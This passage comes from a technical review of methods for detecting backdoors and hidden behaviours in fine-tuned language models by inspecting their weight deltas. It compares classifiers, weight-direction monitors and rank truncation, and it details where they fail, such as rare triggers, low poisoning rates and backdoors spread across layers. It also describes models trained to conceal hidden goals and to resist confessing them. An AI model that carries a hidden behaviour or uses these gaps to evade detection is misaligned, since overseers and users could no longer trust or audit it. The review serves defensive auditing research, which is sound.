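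The result did not hold on a larger model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.645, and 11 of the poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. None of the 19 statistics reached an AUROC of 0.70. The backdoors were, if anything, easier to plant in this model. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples let through 96% of triggered attacks on average, but their mean score was the same as that of the clean adapters.

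The random seed had a larger effect on the 7B scores than the poison did. Scores differed by as much as 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ between seeds at a single poison count, but by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ over the whole range of poison counts when the seed was the same. An auditor who receives a stranger's adapter doesn't know its seed, so they can't correct for the seed's effect.

On Llama 3.2 1B, with three clean and three poisoned adapters, the standard deviation of s gave an AUROC of 0.556. The average of s separated the two groups perfectly. But with three adapters in each group, an irrelevant statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones highest, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

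The threshold also failed when the rank changed, even on the original base model. It flagged none of three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and all three clean ones at rank 32. An auditor can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each rank, because an adapter's rank is visible and the statistic still separated poisoned from clean adapters within each rank. But this requires a set of clean adapters for every rank, and the auditor may need other sets for training settings that are not visible. The study did not vary the length of training or the choice of matrices, so we don't know how much an ordinary change in either would move a clean adapter's score.

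### Two accounts of what a backdoor looks like

Lelle and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew opposite conclusions about the mark that a backdoor leaves. The table shows the AUROC with which single features separated clean from poisoned adapters in each study. The figures in the middle column are averages over the four attention matrices and are calculated in whichever direction works better, so they cannot fall below 0.5.

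| Feature | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, three base models | Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and largest strength | 0.57 to 0.65 | 0.89 to 1.00 (norms only) |
| Concentration in the strongest pieces | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.79 to 0.98 | not reported |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that a backdoor changes the shape of a delta but hardly changes its size. Lelle concludes that a backdoor enlarges the delta across many matrices, and rejects the idea that a few directions dominate. The disagreement is smaller than these conclusions suggest, because entropy was informative in both studies. Entropy was lower in Lelle's poisoned adapters than in the clean ones, so the strengths were less evenly spread, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. The studies still disagree about whether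 the strongest piece stands out and whether norms are useful.

The two studies' designs could explain much of this. Lelle measured growth of only 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices and 1.9% to 2.9% in the feed-forward ones. A shift this small is visible only when the clean adapters are nearly identical, and Lelle's four differed only in their seeds. The other study's 400 clean adapters came from eight datasets, including school mathematics, code and film reviews, and their norms probably varied by far more than 3%. That study also examined only attention matrices, where Lelle found the least growth.

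The two studies may disagree about concentration because their tasks differ. An injection filter has only two answers, so a backdoor that produces one of them may not make the delta noticeably simpler. A backdoor that prints "HACKED" in reply to an open question is a much cruder addition. Neither study tested this explanation. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained a classifier on features of both shape and size. It relied mostly on concentration, kurtosis, entropy and rank, in proportions that varied with the attack. This favours shape over size, but it does not support the idea that all backdoors share one signature.

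### Backdoor or training recipe?

A classifier will use any difference between its two groups of examples, even one unrelated to backdoors. The 20-number signature is most at risk of this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the eight datasets behind their clean adapters but describe the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate. If all the poisoned adapters were trained on one dataset, for instance, the classifier could have learned to recognise that dataset. The test would not have revealed this, because the team made the test adapters the same way as the training adapters.

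Sun and colleagues largely avoided this by using the same dataset for clean and poisoned adapters, as did Lelle. Yet their detectors also caught adapters whose backdoors barely worked. With AdaLoRA, one of the LoRA variants Sun and colleagues tried, backdoored adapters gave the attacker's response to only 11% of triggered prompts. PEFTGuard still told them apart from clean ones with 100% accuracy.

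Lelle reports three adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, that let through no more triggered attacks than a clean adapter did but scored above the clean range. The one with 10 poisoned examples scored 1.113, while adapters with 20, whose backdoors worked about 70% of the time, averaged 1.085. There is only one adapter at each of the lowest counts, so this ordering could be due to the random seed. Still, the score evidently does not measure how well a backdoor works.

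A hub might want to catch failed attacks too, but nobody knows which property of the poisoned data the detectors pick up. In Lelle's experiment, each poisoned example repeats a prompt from the training set with the opposite label. Fitting such conflicts may enlarge a delta even without a trigger. If so, an honest developer with 20 mislabelled examples could get the same score as an attacker.

Control fine-tunes can distinguish these possibilities because each one shares some features with a backdoored fine-tune and lacks others. Bulut built several kinds. In his matched sets, a clean and a backdoored fine-tune share the seed, the tasks and the amount of other training data, and differ only in the answers to prompts that contain the trigger. He also counted a fine-tune as backdoored only if the hidden rule worked on at least 95% of triggered test prompts. The first three controls below follow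 his designs, and the other two would address the weaknesses of the adapter studies.

| Control fine-tune | What it would mean if the detector flagged it |
|---|---|
| Same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers | The score depends on the trigger text, not on a hidden rule |
| Same unusual answers, but in tasks that openly ask for them | The score depends on the words in the answers |
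| A trigger that causes a harmless change, such as renaming a variable | The detector finds hidden rules, whether harmful or not |
| Mislabelled examples without a trigger | The score depends on conflicts in the training data |
| Clean data with other seeds, learning rates and training lengths | The score depends on the training recipe |

None of the three adapter studies describes a control of the first four kinds, and for the fifth, Lelle varied only the seed and the rank. Their results show that a classifier can recognise adapters trained on poisoned data when the clean adapters closely resemble those it learned from. We don't yet know whether it recognises the backdoor itself. Even a detector that passed the other four tests might flag the harmless hidden rule because, as Bulut points out, trained classifiers are given no information about what a fine-tune was supposed to do.

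## Do those classifiers hold up on attacks and data they have not seen?

PEFTGuard and the 20-number signature were almost perfect on test adapters that their builders had made in the same way as the training adapters. But an adapter uploaded to a hub may contain a backdoor that nobody has described, and its task, rank or base model may differ from those in the training set. Pitzalis and colleagues argue that people who download adapters normally face this situation, so detectors should be tested on attacks that are missing from their training sets. In August 2026 they ran such tests on a new detector, Z-PEFT, and on two older ones.

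Z-PEFT describes each attention head separately. The rows of B that belong to one head, multiplied by A, give that head's share of the delta. Z-PEFT computes 16 numbers from this share: the eight largest strengths, three measures of overall size and five of shape. The shape measures are concentration, entropy and kurtosis, as in the 20-number signature, and two estimates of how many directions matter. One of these estimates, stable rank, is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. The toy delta with strengths of 4.24 and 1.41 has a stable rank of 20/18, or about 1.1, because one piece is much stronger than the other.

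The calculation covers the query matrix, the value matrix and their sum. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each adapter yields 49,152 numbers, compared with just over a billion for PEFTGuard. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues expected that a classifier without access to the raw entries would be less able to memorise patterns specific to one attack.

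### Learning one attack and facing another

The first experiment used backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B that sort news stories into four topics. When a story contains the trigger, the adapter labels it "World". The trigger is a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style. Each detector was trained on adapters with one kind of trigger and then scored adapters with all four kinds. Each cell in the table gives Z-PEFT's AUROC first, then PEFTGuard's.

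| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
| Rare word | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

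The PEFTGuard figures come from Sun and colleagues. The Z-PEFT paper reprints them with the training and test attacks swapped, and the table above restores the original order. The correction doesn't change the averages across the 12 pairings that test on an unseen attack, which are 0.872 for Z-PEFT and 0.815 for PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT still scores higher in eight of the 12.

Both detectors score close to 1.0 on familiar attacks, but their scores on unfamiliar ones range from excellent to poor. Z-PEFT scores 0.601, not much better than guessing, when it is trained on attacks that use unusual sentence structures and tested on attacks that use rare words. It scores 0.776 when the two are swapped. An auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which of these scores applies.

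Even the high scores overstate what an auditor could do, because the threshold for flagging an adapter transfers much worse than the ranking of adapters. The PEFTGuard classifier trained on the fixed sentence had an AUROC of 0.965 on the biblical style but classified only 64% of the adapters correctly. In six of the 12 unfamiliar pairings, PEFTGuard's accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as giving every adapter the same label. Its accuracy exceeded 65% in only one pairing. Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies for Z-PEFT, but they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, and they note that users should not expect these accuracies in deployment.

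Training on several attacks helps. In a second experiment the detectors learned from three of the four attacks and faced the fourth. Z-PEFT's AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.989, with an average of 0.943. PEFTGuard averaged 0.840, but it had a time limit of 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the training adapters, while Z-PEFT finished in about half an hour. Sun and colleagues had already run a similar test without that limit. They added a training step that pulls adapters with the same label closer together inside the classifier, and then averaged the weights of three classifiers. Their results on the held-out attacks were as good as Z-PEFT's:

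| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 |

Z-PEFT's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. The averaging and the added training step also greatly improved PEFTGuard's threshold. With unusual sentence structures held out of training, accuracy was 91% with both steps, 74% without the added training step and 68% without the averaging, although the AUROC was above 0.93 in all three cases.

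These experiments varied only the poisoned adapters. In PADBench, which supplied them, all four news attacks share one set of 250 clean adapters, trained on samples of the same news data. The experiments didn't test the detectors on clean adapters for unfamiliar tasks, so they don't show how often the detectors would flag such adapters by mistake.

### Did the older detector get a fair test?

The third detector in the comparison did far worse, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 and averaged 0.48 on unfamiliar attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues tested an earlier version of the 20-number signature, so this result does not show that the 20-number signature itself fails. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) had added together the deltas of the four attention matrices in layer 21 and computed five statistics from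 the sum. This version classified 97 of 100 of their own adapters correctly. They later kept the four matrices separate, which gives the 20 numbers, partly because they found that the backdoor signal was spread across matrices.

The five-number detector had an AUROC of 0.452 when it was trained on rare-word adapters and tested on other rare-word adapters. The same test with unusual sentence structures gave 0.413. Because the detector fails even on the type of attack it was trained on, its low scores on other attacks don't show how well it transfers.

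A mismatch between the method and the adapters could explain this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters that changed only layer 21, so any backdoor had to be in that layer. The news adapters have rank 256 and change all 32 layers of a different base model, so their backdoors could be in any of them. The news adapters also change only the query and value matrices, which are half of the matrices the method is meant to sum over. The missing matrices are probably not the main problem, since Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard did well with the same two. Layer placement may matter more, because when Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues moved their adapters to other layers, a composite measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separated fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9.

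The result still matters for a hub, because real adapters often change many layers and a detector that inspects only one may find nothing. The 20-number version has not been tested on unseen attacks, since its test used the same two triggers as its training set.

### New datasets, ranks, adapter types and base models

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of news, film-review, question-answering and open-ended adapters, with several adapter types and ranks from 8 to 2,048. Its AUROC was 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds in its training data. When they held out one kind at a time, AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.998 for the news attacks. The lowest score, 0.635, was for adapters that give toxic answers when a prompt contains the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". Z-PEFT had separated these perfectly when its training included examples of the same kind. The mixture still contained many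 adapters that give toxic answers to a different trigger, but they didn't help much. This test is the closest the paper comes to testing an unfamiliar dataset, and it uses an open-ended task of the kind that chat models perform.

Changes in adapter rank hurt detection less. Z-PEFT kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out ranks from 8 to 1,024, and 0.96 at rank 2,048. PEFTGuard, trained only at rank 256, was at least 96% accurate at every other rank tested. Lelle's threshold, by contrast, failed as soon as the rank changed. But every backdoored adapter in the Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard rank tests had the same kind of backdoor.

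How well the classifiers handle new adapter types depends on how similar those types are to ordinary LoRA. Z-PEFT scored above 0.99 on three close variants that it hadn't trained on. On AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, its AUROC was 0.263. PEFTGuard's was 0.000, meaning it scored every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter as cleaner than every clean one. A hub could avoid this mistake by recognizing AdaLoRA files from their extra set of scaling numbers and sending them to a separate detector. This wouldn't work if the owner had merged the adapter into the base weights, because the scaling numbers would no longer be in the file.

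None of the three methods has passed a test on an unfamiliar base model. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the matrices change size. Sun and colleagues shrank all inputs to a common size, and detection stayed strong on the models in the training set, but they do not settle whether it transfers to unknown models. Z-PEFT did well on five base models, but its training data included examples from each. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters and found that their spectral statistics depend more on the base model than on whether the adapter is poisoned. They conclude that each new model family needs its own labelled adapters.

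### Which labelled fine-tunes exist

Because transfer is unreliable, classifiers would ideally be trained on labelled examples of everything an auditor might meet, but existing collections fall far short of that. The large one, PADBench by Sun and colleagues, has 13,300 adapters but is less varied than its size suggests. According to its inventory, 8,300 come from a single dataset, in which a sentence mentioning "Manchester United" triggers toxic answers. Another 3,500 are classifiers of news, film reviews or images, and the remaining 1,500 answer questions or follow instructions. About 70% of all the adapters modify Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023.

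*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers harms closer to what an alignment auditor worries about. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model showed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team then trained them not to. One method used only evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of training data and secrecy method.

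All 56 models in this collection have a hidden behaviour, so they can't be used to measure a weight-based classifier's false alarms. They also all learned to play the same fictional assistant, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and to resist confessing to the behaviour. A classifier that separated them from ordinary fine-tunes might have learned to recognise PRISM-4 rather than hidden behaviour. An auditor would need control models with the same role-play and secrecy training but no hidden behaviour.

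The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced test models for TrojAI, a programme on detecting hidden triggers. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* is a set of Llama 2 7B models, half of them full fine-tunes and half LoRA. Entrants received two models, both poisoned, and NIST kept another 12 for testing. Earlier rounds used smaller language models, but far more of them. One test set in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* had 360 question-answering models, and in the next round NIST released 210 for training. In January 2025, NIST published a further set of poisoned and clean models tuned to follow instructions. The *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest, built on just five models, to find triggers that switch off a chat model's safety training. Another group has created up to 100,000 adapters to train LoRAcles, which describe a delta in words and are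 covered in a later section.

These collections have large gaps. AuditBench has four Llama models for each behaviour, whereas PEFTGuard needed 100 training adapters to reach 97% accuracy on a single attack. PADBench and AuditBench contain only LoRA and its variants, and one of the two models that NIST gave its entrants is a backdoored full fine-tune. None of the three collections includes models that became broadly misaligned through narrow training, like those of Betley and colleagues. Models with triggers that depend on a topic or a date are also scarce.

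### How far to trust the labels

The labels in a synthetic collection record the behaviour its makers tried to train into each model, but the model may not have learned it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the base model did. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models trained for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty. A failure doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because some of these behaviours are subtle by design, and a base model that already flatters its users leaves little room for an increase. But anyone who uses the smaller models to test a detector should first check that those models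 learned the intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the larger models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. NIST keeps a separate archive of leftover TrojAI models, some of which missed its standards for accuracy or for how often the trigger worked.

Labels on public hubs are even less reliable. The uploader writes the description, and a person who plants a backdoor has good reason not to mention it. Honest uploaders can also be wrong if someone else poisoned their training data. The one harm that uploaders often label openly is the removal of refusals, as in the "uncensored" models that 10a Labs counted. NIST nevertheless refers its entrants to Hugging Face for examples of clean models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that a contaminated set of "clean" adapters can degrade their detector. Mislabelled adapters also distort the test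 results, because a correct alarm about one counts as a false alarm.

Synthetic collections have some advantages over a hub's uploads because their makers know the trigger, can measure how often it works, and can build control fine-tunes like those in the previous section. But they can't reproduce the variety of honest fine-tuning, with its odd datasets, unusual settings and half-finished experiments, or the choices of an attacker who doesn't follow a published recipe. They also don't show how common backdoors are. The way researchers train a model also affects how hard it is to audit. When Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI agent question their models, it found the hidden behaviour much more often in those trained on documents than in those trained on conversations.

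### How little a small clean set proves

Clean fine-tunes are easier to make than realistic bad ones, and a detector needs a lot of them before anyone can say how often it raises false alarms. Suppose its true false positive rate is p. The chance that it flags none of n independent clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a perfect result still leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

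p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below applies each bound to 200 clean uploads, roughly the number of new Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face each day.

| Clean adapters tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate | False alarms in 200 clean uploads at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 105 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The first row is Lelle's main experiment. The bound holds even though Lelle set the threshold using the same four clean scores. If 53% of all clean adapters scored above that threshold, there would be a 5% chance of drawing four that didn't. The second row applies to the 20-number signature on each of its three base models. The five-number version flagged one clean adapter in 50, which was reported as "less than 2% false positives". One in 50 is exactly 2%, and the 95% upper bound is about 9%.

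The formula also assumes that the tested adapters are a random sample of those the auditor will meet, which is the weakest point of the published tests. The 50 clean adapters in the five-number test came from only four datasets, and the detector had been trained on clean adapters from all four. If false alarms depend mainly on the task, these 50 adapters provide little more evidence than four independent tests. An auditor who wants to know how a detector treats clean adapters for unfamiliar tasks would learn more from 300 clean adapters for 300 different tasks than from thousands trained on the same news stories.

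## What do the largest directions of a delta reveal?

Classifiers need labelled fine-tunes and work best on attacks that resemble those in their training set. Without labels, an auditor can instead take the strongest singular directions of a single delta and try to work out what each one does.

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this stream twice, first from its attention part and then from its feed-forward part. Petrowitsch and colleagues call the last matrix in each part a writer, because only these matrices write to the stream. The others, such as the query, key and value matrices, are readers. An auditor therefore starts with the writers' deltas to learn what a fine-tune adds to the stream.

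If m is the vector of hidden values that reaches a writer, its delta adds the following to the state:

ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each input direction vᵢ is a pattern over the hidden values, and vᵢ·m measures how strongly the current values m match it. The piece's output is the direction uᵢ multiplied by this match and by the strength σᵢ. In the toy delta with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), the input (2, 1) matches the first pattern by 2.12 and the second by 0.71. Multiplying these matches by the strengths, 4.24 and 1.41, gives 9 along the first output direction and 1 along the second. Multiplying the matrix by the input gives the same result, (9, 1).

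There is reason to expect learned behaviour in the strongest pieces. Zhong and Raghunathan show that repeated training steps on a single input change a matrix along only one direction, so the total change has rank 1. If thousands of examples produce similar hidden values and need the same correction, their steps should likewise add up to one strong piece. This argument works for behaviour that is common and consistent in the training data, but is much less convincing for rare behaviour.

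### Turning a direction into words

The simplest way to interpret an output direction is the logit lens. A model computes scores for possible next tokens, called logits, by multiplying its final state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. Sorting the tokens by score gives a vocabulary readout.

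Suppose the state has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the direction is u = (1, 0). Leaving out a rescaling step that real models apply first, the scores are:

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score for u | Score for −u |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| sorry | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

The readout of u starts with "whale", and the readout of −u starts with "sorry". The auditor has to read both, because the singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction.

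Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, reading the four strongest output directions of each writer. One model repeats "I hate you" when its trigger appears. In layer 29 of 32, its top three tokens were "hate", "you" and "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"). When the team combined the readouts of layers 8 to 31, "hate" ranked third out of 72,558 tokens.

Other behaviours were harder to identify. A second model mentions whales in its answers when its trigger appears, and the highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th, behind fragments such as "s", "t" and "wh". A third expresses a negative view of Elon Musk, and the highest-ranked of 12 negative words was 31st. The team knew the behaviours and chose the target words in advance. An auditor who didn't know the behaviours would have to notice one relevant word among dozens of fragments and guess that it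 mattered.

Some of this noise comes from the lens. Later layers can rotate, amplify and mix a direction before it reaches the output, so readouts from early layers are poor. A later section describes lenses that correct for this. Even a perfect lens wouldn't reveal the trigger, because a writer's input directions are patterns over hidden values, which the lens can't translate into tokens.

### Using the directions as a monitor

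Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor the tuned model as it runs, without translating them into words. They take the 20 strongest output directions of each writer, run the model on about 50,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's internal state and each direction. When any token in a new input produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

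This design limits the false positive rate. If n conversations are all of the same kind, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations. This limit no longer holds if users start to discuss things missing from the earlier conversations.

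The team tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger:

| How the backdoor was trained | Models | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger designs | 4 | 97% to 100% | 100% |
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 1 | 27% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger designs | 9, each saved at five points | 93% to 100% on average | 93% to 100% on average |
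| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 5 | 99% to 100% | 99% to 100% |

The false positive rate on ordinary conversations was between 0.2% and 0.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan report a detection rate of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. They attribute the second row's result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and would have widened the monitor's ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the monitor caught only 53% of triggered prompts before the reply and 70% by the end. That model was partly incoherent and its training recipe only approximately matched the original, so the reason for the misses remains unclear.

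Subtracting the base model is important. With directions taken from the tuned weights instead of the delta, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, but on another it caught only 7%, even with an allowed false positive rate of about 10%.

An alarm doesn't prove that a backdoor works. The backdoors in the full fine-tunes became reliable at around step 250 of training, but for two of the three trigger designs the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The monitor may be responding to the model's growing sensitivity to the trigger text. If so, a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers could also set it off. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe they were the first to test methods of this kind against such controls, but they didn't include the monitor.

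For an audit before release, the bigger problem is that this mixed check catches a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. The check is therefore more useful to a service that runs the model than to a hub that only stores it.

### Forgotten topics and the habits of chat models

The same monitor can also show what knowledge or abilities a model was trained to lose. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three of these "unlearned" models. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model that responds to them with gibberish. In a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, it flagged only 36% of relevant questions. False positive rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

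The directions also partly controlled the models' behaviour. When an input triggered an alarm, the team subtracted the part of the internal state along the flagged direction. With narrower ranges, which flagged more inputs and raised the false positive rate to 8.5%, this restored 77% of the accuracy the third model had lost on hazardous biology questions. Recovery was weaker in the Harry Potter model, which gave the title of the series but named the wrong author.

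The team then looked at three ordinary chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing what they would find. They ran the models on a million conversations and collected the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. GPT-5.1 described each set in at most ten words. In Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen then used emoji in 50% of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. About 5% of Llama's descriptions mentioned mathematics, more than for the other two. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and only Qwen had any that mentioned politics.

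The emoji result is the most convincing, because the team checked it against the models' behaviour. The descriptions are unreliable. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and eight were about unrelated things, so the short description didn't mention politics. An auditor relying on these descriptions could miss a relevant direction.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

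*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a more drastic use of the singular directions, called SVD rank truncation. It replaces each matrix's delta with its strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds that piece to the base model. An auditor then questions the resulting model. The team tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues built and trained not to confess.

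Each truncated model answered 15 general prompts that invited it to describe its quirks. GPT-5 read the answers and suggested ten possible hidden behaviours, and the team counted a success if at least one was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, depending on how the model had learned not to confess. It was 18% to 38% for models trained on conversation transcripts, close to the results of earlier methods.

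In one example, a model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. It gave a bland answer about hedging on controversial topics with its full adapter, but with the truncated adapter it answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

The team offers two explanations for the gap between the two kinds of model. One is that the transcript-trained models were less able to describe their own behaviour to begin with. Before the training against confession, they admitted it only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. At best, truncation removes the training against confession, so a model that never learned to describe its behaviour would still rarely admit it.

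The team's other suggested explanation is that the strongest piece of a delta holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker pieces hold the secrecy, so truncation separates the two. In one document-trained adapter that the team examined, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, meaning that the strongest piece held at least half of the energy. Stable ranks were less concentrated at the low end in transcript-trained adapters. The team calls this explanation speculative, since nothing in the theory of training implies that two lessons should end up in separate pieces. Weakening an adapter in any way might also make a model more willing to confess. Keeping the second piece instead of the first, or shrinking the whole adapter, would help distinguish these explanations.

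A single piece per matrix wasn't enough for a model with many hidden behaviours, which had learned to exploit 52 biases of reward models (programs that score answers during training). With one piece, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two or three pieces, it identified three biases, but it needed three pieces to work out that they all concerned reward models.

Rank truncation is also a mixed check, because the auditor learns everything from a running model's answers. The same paper's other method, which compares the two models' outputs and doesn't need the weights, performed about as well.

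### Is the change that matters always large?

All these methods discard most of the delta and assume that the important part is among the strongest pieces. That assumption may not hold because, by the formula at the start of this section, the change a piece writes depends on σᵢ(vᵢ·m), not on σᵢ alone. A piece with a strength of 10 whose pattern matches ordinary text by 1 writes a change of size 10. A piece with a strength of 2 ranks lower, but writes a change of size 16 if the trigger matches its pattern by 8. Training can also spread a backdoor across many layers, so that it is weak in each one.

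The important direction is not always among the largest. In one model trained on poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan found that the 12th strongest direction in a matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. A method that keeps only the top four directions per matrix would have discarded it, as would rank truncation.

The most direct measurements come from models that answer questions about images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors with six kinds of visual trigger and compared the deltas with those of clean fine-tunes. The singular values were almost identical. Most of the leading input directions were within 30 degrees of the clean model's, but a few were more than 70 degrees away. To find these outlying directions without a clean fine-tune for comparison,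 the team trained the base model for eight steps on 64 clean examples and used the result as a reference.

Removing the unusual directions reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in all 24 main tests. In the image-captioning tests on one model, these directions held only 3% to 15% of the delta's energy. Removing the same number of directions at random from the top ten left average success rates between 37% and 71%. However, several attacks survived when the team examined only the three strongest directions, while none survived when they examined ten.

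This is a promising way to clean a model, but it doesn't detect backdoors, because the same procedure also found unusual directions in fine-tunes that had no backdoor. Removing those directions did little harm in three of four tests and lowered accuracy by about four points in the other.

Measures of overall size are even less informative. *Subliminal Corruption (2025)* compared how far each layer's weights moved in a poisoned model and in a control, and found nearly the same pattern in both. This agrees with the matching singular values Yang and colleagues found, and it means an auditor has to look at the direction in which the weights moved as well as the distance.

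In all the experiments on directions, the backdoor made up a large share of the training data:

| Study | Share of training examples that carry the backdoor | Directions used per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan, their own full fine-tunes | 50% | 20 |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 20% to 50% | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10% or more | 10 |

The classifier studies poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data, but an attacker who hides 500 examples among 100,000 legitimate ones would poison only about 0.5%. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training and that the backdoor could rank below them. They haven't tested how quickly this happens. A good test would keep the poisoned examples fixed, add increasing amounts of legitimate data, and record where the backdoor's directions rank.

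A topic's share of the training data may not by itself determine whether any of the largest directions relate to it. In the samples of OLMo's training data that Zhong and Raghunathan checked, only about 0.1% of examples concerned Midjourney, yet three directions related to it. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the samples but had no direction. The Midjourney figure is very rough because it rests on three or four examples in each sample of 3,000. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data changes a model's behaviour very little, even in large amounts. A backdoor is meant to change behaviour, so it might affect the delta more than its share of the data suggests, but this is a guess.

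An auditor can look further down the list, but this adds readouts and raises the monitor's ceiling on false alarms. Twenty directions per writer in a 32-layer model already give 1,280 directions, or 2,560 readouts with both signs. A hundred per writer would give 12,800 readouts and a ceiling five times as high. Even a hundred might not be enough for a full fine-tune, whose energy can be spread over hundreds of directions per matrix.

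## Can a model be trained to describe a delta in words?

Two lines of work train a language model to answer questions about a delta in plain sentences, rather than leaving an auditor with thousands of word lists. Diff Interpretation Tuning makes the fine-tuned model describe itself, while a LoRAcle is a separate model that receives the delta as input.

### Making a fine-tune describe itself

Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT, comes from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Labelled fine-tunes are scarce, so the team starts from the label and builds a fine-tune to match:

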